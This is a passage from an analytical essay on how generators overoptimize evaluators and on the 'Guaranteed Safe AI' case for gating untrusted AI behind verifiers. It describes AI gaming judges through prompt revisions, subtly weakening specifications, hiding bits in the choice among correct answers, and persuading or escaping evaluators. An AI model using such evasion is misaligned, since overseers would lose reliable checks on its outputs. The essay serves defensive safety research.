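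The direction of the padding result is more reliable than its size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, padding always lowered the true score compared with exact training, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, while the original runs lost 0.218 on average. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. In one comparison, a model that started out better at the task lost 0.087 and a weaker one lost 0.017, so exploiting the flaw may require some skill. All the models were small, and the task is unusual in having an exact answer.

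An audit can also reveal problems before training. The one the researchers ran at that stage measured a selection error of 0.21 for the last evaluator in the table. It caught the flaw partly because they had written test explanations to expose particular weaknesses, including some that cited every feature. An audit that used only the untrained model's explanations would have contained fewer such cases.

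### Weights, selections and prompts

A system can adapt to an evaluator without changing a model's weights, for example by repeatedly revising a prompt and keeping the version with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing weights, selecting among answers and revising prompts. In a case from Wahi's earlier work, one prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

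No ranking of the three methods by how dangerous they are holds in general, even though weight changes can alter a model most. Wahi shows this with a made-up example of five possible answers. The most common answer, with a probability of 50%, is worthless, and the best has a probability of 16%. A single random answer has an average true value of 0.31. Of the two evaluators, one overrates two rare, poor answers, and the other overrates the common worthless one. The table shows the average true value when each method optimises as hard as the example allows. Simple formulas stand in for training and prompting.

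| Method | Rare answers overrated | Common answer overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited changes to a prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first evaluator, limited prompt changes do best because they can't concentrate on the rarest answer. With the second, that limit doesn't help because the overrated answer is already common. These figures are arithmetic and don't measure how often real systems fail, but they are enough to refute a universal ranking.

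The example also illustrates the n-fold bound. With the first evaluator, best-of-n reaches its highest average value, 0.68, at n = 8. The highest-scoring answer is a poor one with a base probability of 0.5%. At n = 8 the system returns it 3.9% of the time, just under the bound of 8 × 0.5% = 4%.

Wahi gives a bound that covers all three methods. If the evaluator's errors lie within a range of width M, and optimisation moves the system d nats from its original behavior, the average amount by which the evaluator overrates answers rises by at most M√(d/2). With M = 1, a move of 0.02 nats can add at most 0.1. A move of 2 nats, slightly more than best-of-16, can add up to 1, which is the full width of the error range, so the bound is no longer informative. Limiting the number of words that may change in a prompt does not give this protection, because a single line can change a model's behavior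 completely.

One easy precaution is to include some test items with deliberately wrong answer keys. Honest work should not produce the keyed answer, so a pass suggests that the generator has obtained the key. Wahi treats a pass as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because an ambiguous question or a bug could also cause one.

### Soundness against every generator

Each error rate so far depends on the generator it was measured with. Some evaluators instead have a worst-case guarantee that limits false acceptance even if an adversary with unlimited computing power writes the candidates.

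In an interactive proof, the evaluator asks questions that the generator can answer reliably only if its claim is true. Suppose the generator claims that two networks of points and lines differ in more than how their points are labelled. The evaluator secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough generator can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no information about the choice, and any answer is right half the time. After 20 rounds, the evaluator accepts a false claim with probability 1 in 1,048,576. This is a worst-case f, so it holds however powerful the generator is, provided the generator cannot find out the evaluator's random choices.

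A certifying algorithm returns evidence along with each answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of testing whether a network's points can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also supplies the colouring, which anyone can check line by line. If it answers no, it supplies a closed loop with an odd number of lines, which can't be coloured because the colours would have to alternate around it. The user doesn't need to know why such a loop always exists when there is no colouring, or how the program found it. If a bug makes the program give a wrong answer, the evidence will fail the check.

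Proof-carrying code applies the idea to software from strangers. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a system in which the core of an operating system publishes a safety policy, which might allow a program to read a packet of network data but no other memory. Whoever supplies a program must attach a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the program. As Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, this needs no cryptography and no outside authority. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or why. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the system rejects it, or the altered program still obeys the policy. The proof covers only the policy, so the program may still be slow or useless.

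These methods need a claim precise enough to be true or false, and a kind of evidence that a false claim cannot have, except with a small, known probability. Most evaluators lack one or both. Nobody has written down a complete definition of a good essay, so a reward model's high score cannot prove that an essay is good. A programming task may have an exact specification, but a wrong program can still pass a fixed set of tests. McConnell and colleagues say they know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but that for many problems nobody has yet found a suitable form of evidence.

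The checker must also be right about every input, including malformed ones that no ordinary generator would write, as the Collatz "disproof" showed for Lean's kernel. This is more realistic for a short checker, and McConnell and colleagues point out that it may be feasible to formally prove the checker correct even when proving the whole program correct is not. The generator must also have no way to alter the checker or its verdict.

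Ordinary tests can give a weaker guarantee of this kind if the evaluator draws fresh random inputs after receiving the program and has a trusted way to find the right outputs, such as a slow but simple program. A program that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs passes k such tests with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. With ε = 1% and k = 1,000, that bound is about 1 in 23,000, whoever wrote the program. The stored table of 20 outputs would almost certainly fail. But a program that is wrong on only one input in a billion would almost always pass 1,000 tests, and an adversarial generator can choose which input that is.

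## The safety argument from a strong evaluator

Proof-carrying code lets an operating system run a stranger's program safely without knowing anything about the stranger. Some AI safety researchers hope to treat powerful AI systems the same way. The AI would propose programs, designs or plans, and people would use only those that pass a strong check. The argument depends on five premises:

1. People and machines act on a candidate only if the evaluator has accepted it.
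2. The specification rules out all the harms that matter.
3. The evaluator accepts only candidates that meet the specification, whatever the generator proposes.
4. Candidates cannot affect the evaluator or the outside world before the verdict.
5. Enough useful candidates pass that people keep the check in place.

If all five premises are true, nobody has to trust the generator. Even if it were badly trained or hostile, the evaluator would still block its harmful proposals. The first four premises are enough to keep harmful candidates out while they hold. The fifth concerns whether they will continue to hold, since people may weaken or avoid a check they get little use from.

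### Who makes this argument

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from the limits of testing. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They write that "any output must be approved by the verifier", and that the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone can interpret it.

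Dalrymple went on to direct a programme based on this idea at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple hopes to use "black-box advanced AI systems to do the hard work of searching for proofs", while a simple checker decides whether the proofs are right. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, makes the argument more directly in the comments on Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Once a trusted system has checked the proof, Omohundro writes, people can "safely use the designs or actions from an untrusted AI".

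Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) makes a weaker claim for a similar design. Some AI models produce many different plans, other models and people compare and criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets. Most plans are discarded, and "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures*, leaves the final choice to people.

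Drexler's design includes no proof, so the critics will sometimes accept a bad plan, and critics built from similar models will often make the same mistakes. A good explanation is also weak evidence that a plan is safe if the generator is skilled at explaining. Drexler argues only that separating the roles makes imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic. His argument supports relying less on trust in the generator, but it falls well short of showing that no trust is needed.

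### Acting only on accepted outputs

Rejecting a candidate is safe only if the system can safely do without it. If the evaluator rejects a self-driving car's next manoeuvre at motorway speed, the car still has to do something. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup has to be verified in advance, because it takes over when the evaluator has accepted no plan.

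A backup also makes the evaluator's work easier. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement in which the evaluator checks only whether the backup could still restore safety after the main controller's next move. Suppose the backup brakes hard and stops a car within 60 metres. The evaluator can then accept any manoeuvre that leaves at least 60 metres of clear road ahead, without predicting the rest of the journey.

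People also need to know that the system they are running is the one the evaluator checked. Dickson imagines a DNA synthesis machine that comes with a proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences. The buyer can check the proof, but has no easy way to tell whether the machine's circuits match the ones in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, still lists this as an open problem in the 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*.

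Even a perfect gatekeeper controls only the AI systems behind it, and anyone can run an open model without one. The original thesis included the hope of building an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. According to the revision, a timely consensus has become less likely. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, also states that rapid progress has refuted the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

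ARIA has responded by concentrating on cybersecurity, where verified software can protect people from AI systems that nobody is checking. It is spending £22m on eight projects to test whether AI can produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. This would usefully make the likely targets of an untrusted AI harder to attack, but the original argument was about making the AI's own outputs safe to use.

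### Harms the specification leaves out

A commenter on Dickson's essay gives a hard case that involves only software. A program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet, and the requests happen to trigger an unknown bug. A specification can list the requests the program may make, but to forbid the program from breaking anything, it would have to describe every other system on the internet, including unknown bugs. The specification could forbid all outside contact, but then the program would be useless for most purposes.

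Specifications for the physical world have the same gap. The original ARIA thesis gives an example specification that limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This sensibly defines one harm, but an AI that met the specification could still bankrupt a hospital or poison a lake unless the specification also covered those harms.

Safety specifications can also be overoptimized because, as Dalrymple and colleagues warn, designers often have to use a measurable substitute for the harm they care about. The n-fold bound gives little protection against a generator that plans how to exploit the substitute.

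In reply, Ammann accepts much of this and narrows the claim to well-understood fields, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where engineers can state which conditions the system must never enter. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.

The gap also affects the conclusion that nobody has to trust the generator. Specifications for complex systems take a great deal of work to write, and the ARIA programme aims to use AI to help. A checker can catch an untrusted AI's false proof but not a specification the AI has subtly weakened, as misstated theorems have already shown in mathematics. Ammann's revised thesis says that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. It adds that how much the programme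 can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof that a plan is safe is a proof about a model of the world, and Dickson's main objection is that nobody has good enough models of the things people fear most. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had a formal guarantee that covered only software bugs. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so by that estimate about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfectly verified.

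Biology is much harder to model than a landing. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless.

Ammann replies that a model can be imprecise and still be correct. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the verifier proves the plan safe at every temperature below 50, the exact temperature doesn't matter. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and much that could not. On this view, an evaluator could show, without simulating a body, that a virus cannot infect people. It could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair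 might let it enter a cell.

This answers the claim that safety requires a complete simulation, but the test has two weaknesses. It would reject some helpful gene therapies, as Ammann notes, and it covers only one harm, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass. We may be far from being able to run even this narrow test. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that verifying biological safety would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

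People are harder still to model. Ammann wants to use the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter on Ammann's reply asks what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. The safest model, which allows for a person doing anything after reading a message, would be sound, but no message could pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues see a general reason for optimism in the fact that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs to predict only one route to harm, while a verifier has to rule out every route. People also have to be able to audit the verifier's model, and they may be unable to read an AI's own model.

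The dispute is partly about how strong a guarantee the approach offers. Dickson reads its supporters as expecting proofs that failure is impossible, and regards anything less as an ordinary engineering estimate. Ammann points to a middle case, a proof that the probability of failure is at most, say, 1%. Such a proof is stronger than an estimate, but it holds only if the model behind it is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the system while it runs and switch to the backup if the world stops matching the model. Another commenter objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but monitoring lets operators check whether the model is still accurate.

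The best evidence for the approach comes from software, where the model can be almost exact. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. The main obstacle there was the effort of writing proofs, and AI systems now write proofs that run to millions of lines. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but argued in the essay that models and specifications would remain the bottleneck, so progress in proving does not refute the argument.

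### Harm that appears years later

Suppose an AI proposes two ways to cut the cost of a city's water supply. The first would raise the pressure enough to burst old pipes, which an engineer can discover in an afternoon by comparing the new pressure with the pipes' ratings. The second would line the pipes with a cheap coating that releases a toxin after eight years, but the water would pass every test anyone can run today.

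The city can measure how often its evaluator misses excessive pressure by submitting 1,000 plans that contain the fault. It can't do the same for coatings, because nobody knows which of them are harmful. If the city approves 100 plans a year and one in 100 has a fault that takes eight years to appear, about eight faulty plans will be in place before the first fault appears, and until then the evaluator's record will look perfect.

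If chemists already understand how the coating breaks down, the world model can include the process, and the verifier only has to check a long enough period. But checking a longer period weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a proof that covers n steps, with a model whose chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. The plan then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. The table shows this lower limit when ε is 0.1% per day.

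| Period covered by the proof | Lowest probability that the plan meets its specification |
|---|---|
| One month | 97% |
| One year | 69% |
| Ten years | 2.6% |

The last figure means that the proof provides almost no assurance over ten years, not that the plan will probably fail. Raising that figure to 99% would require an ε of about three in a million per day.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a short period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes review again. This works well for a controller whose effects stop when it is shut down, but it does little about the pipe coating, which would pass every monthly review until the toxin appeared. By then, the coating might line every pipe in the city.

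If nobody knows about the toxin, no proof about the water will reveal it. A rule against irreversible changes could still help. It might limit any new coating to a few streets for the first ten years, whatever the test results. The toxin would then affect far fewer people, but the city would also wait ten years for the benefits of every harmless coating.

### One error in 10,000

Suppose an evaluator accepts one unsafe candidate in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If it sees 10,000 unsafe candidates, it accepts at least one with probability

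1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

The total includes every unsafe candidate that anyone submits. A hundred operators who each submit 100 will together reach that total, though each runs a risk of only about 1%. Keeping the combined risk below 1% requires a false acceptance rate of about one in a million, and confirming that rate would take about three million unsafe test candidates.

Retries are especially risky if the evaluator can give different verdicts on the same plan, as language models often do. An operator who resubmits an unsafe plan after a rejection gives it another chance to pass. Recording rejections and refusing identical plans would stop this, but small edits would bypass the rule. A deterministic checker always gives the same plan the same verdict, so resubmitting it unchanged doesn't help.

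A proof checker largely avoids the problem when the candidates are ordinary. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says a checker requiring a proof that covers all cases is much harder for an AI to exploit during training than a set of tests. But a hostile generator needs only one bug in the checker to defeat it, such as the one in Lean's kernel.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guarding against hostile provers by training the AI that writes the proofs only on mathematics and computer science. Such an AI would know little about the world and could act on it only by adding to a library of formal facts. The programme later dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems because it expected general frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Those models know a lot about the world, so the safety argument now relies more on the checker.

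### Influence before the verdict

Some evaluators have to run a candidate to judge it. Unless it is isolated, a program under test can delete files or contact other computers before the test ends. A proof checker avoids this risk by reading the program without running it. But reading can also be risky if the evaluator is a person or a language model, because the text of a plan can mislead or persuade the evaluator, and the critics in Drexler's proposal would have to read thousands of plans.

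A correct answer can also carry a hidden message. If 1,024 schedules would all solve a problem, an AI can convey 10 bits through its choice among them, perhaps to another AI that sees the result. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A thousand such tasks could still convey 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text.

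Most practical problems have many acceptable answers, so the specification would have to single one out, for example by requiring the cheapest schedule and breaking ties alphabetically. Proving that no cheaper schedule exists can be very hard, even though checking that a schedule works is easy. Ammann therefore also suggests a looser rule that only limits how much information the choice can contain.

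The evaluator's proofs may not describe the physical machines it runs on. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, starting from simple components that reveal any tampering.

### When nothing useful passes

Dalrymple's thesis says that a system's safety matters only if the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". A strict evaluator makes this harder to achieve because it must reject whatever it cannot prove safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a safe and trusted system cannot also be an artificial general intelligence, as they define these terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if it is assumed to be safe, and an artificial general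 intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

The result does not show how often a safe system would fall short, and the loss may be small in practice. Omohundro answers a similar objection by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design programs to be easy to verify. The generator must then propose candidates that are useful, safe and provable.

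If the generator rarely produces a proposal that is both safe and useful, the operators will be tempted to keep trying. Suppose that 10% of its proposals are unsafe. The evaluator accepts every proposal that is both safe and useful, accepts one in every 10,000 unsafe proposals, and rejects the rest. The operators use the first proposal it accepts.

| Safe and useful proposals | Average tries until one passes | Chance that it is unsafe |
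|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | about 91,000 | 91% |
| None | 100,000 | 100% |

The evaluator and the share of unsafe proposals are the same in every row, so the change in the supply of good proposals alone raises the risk of accepting an unsafe one from 1% to near certainty. Operators can prevent this by limiting retries. If they stop after 1,000 tries, the risk is at most about 1% on any task, even when no good proposal exists.

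The operators may instead make the evaluator more lenient. Suppose a batch of 10,000 proposals contains 1,000 that are safe and useful and 1,000 that are unsafe. A strict setting accepts 10% of the good proposals and one in 10,000 of the unsafe ones, so 100 good proposals pass per batch, and an unsafe one passes about once every ten batches. A lenient setting accepts half of the good proposals and 1% of the unsafe ones, so 500 good proposals and ten unsafe ones pass per batch. The operators would notice the fivefold increase in useful proposals at once, but they might not notice the hundredfold increase in unsafe ones for years.

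Some actions may also bypass the check. If a checked action causes serious harm once in a million times and an unchecked one once in 1,000, then leaving 5% of actions unchecked makes the average risk about 50 times as high as checking all of them.

Cost and competition add to the temptation. Hatfield-Dodds argues that relying on verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A commenter on Drexler's essay guesses that running many independent models would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can reuse specifications and verification tools, so the cost per system should fall.

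The original ARIA thesis estimated what it would take for rival developers to agree to use powerful AI only inside verified systems. The systems would have to provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and making the world safe for unrestricted AI would have to take less than 15 years. These figures come from a simplified game-theoretic model and are only a rough guide, but they show that the programme's founder saw usefulness as a condition of safety from the start.

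Improving the generator can make the system safer, even if the evaluator stays the same, because people have less reason to retry or weaken the check. But a more capable generator may also be better at finding the evaluator's mistakes. Developers would have to measure both effects.

### What a safety case would have to report

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide safety cases with quantitative guarantees. If a safety case relies on the evaluator, a certificate from the proof checker is only a small part of the evidence.

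| Claim | Evidence to report |
|---|---|
| Only accepted outputs take effect | Every route from the generator to an action, the number of times people overrode the check, tests of the backup, and proof that the running system is the one that passed |
| The specification covers the harms that matter | Who wrote and reviewed it, which harms it leaves out, and how many harmful plans written by independent experts it failed to rule out |
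| The evaluator is right about every candidate | For proofs, the software and world model that people must trust. For other checks, the false acceptance rate for each kind of harm, the number of unsafe candidates tested, and which generator produced them |
| The guarantee lasts long enough | The period it covers, the estimated chance of model error per step, and which effects would be irreversible |
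| Candidates cannot act early | What the evaluator runs or reads, and the results of attempts to escape from it, persuade it or send hidden messages through it |
| People will keep using the check | The share of tasks with a useful accepted candidate, the number of tries each one took, and every change to the pass mark |

A developer may leave out the numbers of tries and rejections because they look like a record of failed attempts. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether an accepted plan passed on the first try or after 90,000 others had failed.

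The case should also add up the risks. Suppose reviewers estimate a 5% chance that the specification omits a serious harm, a 3% chance that the world model fails during the approved period, a 1% chance that someone bypasses the check with serious results, and a one-in-a-billion chance that the proof checker makes an error. The chance that at least one of these happens is then at most about 9%. Making the proof checker a thousand times more reliable would barely change that figure, while halving the chance of a gap in the specification would lower it to 6.5%.
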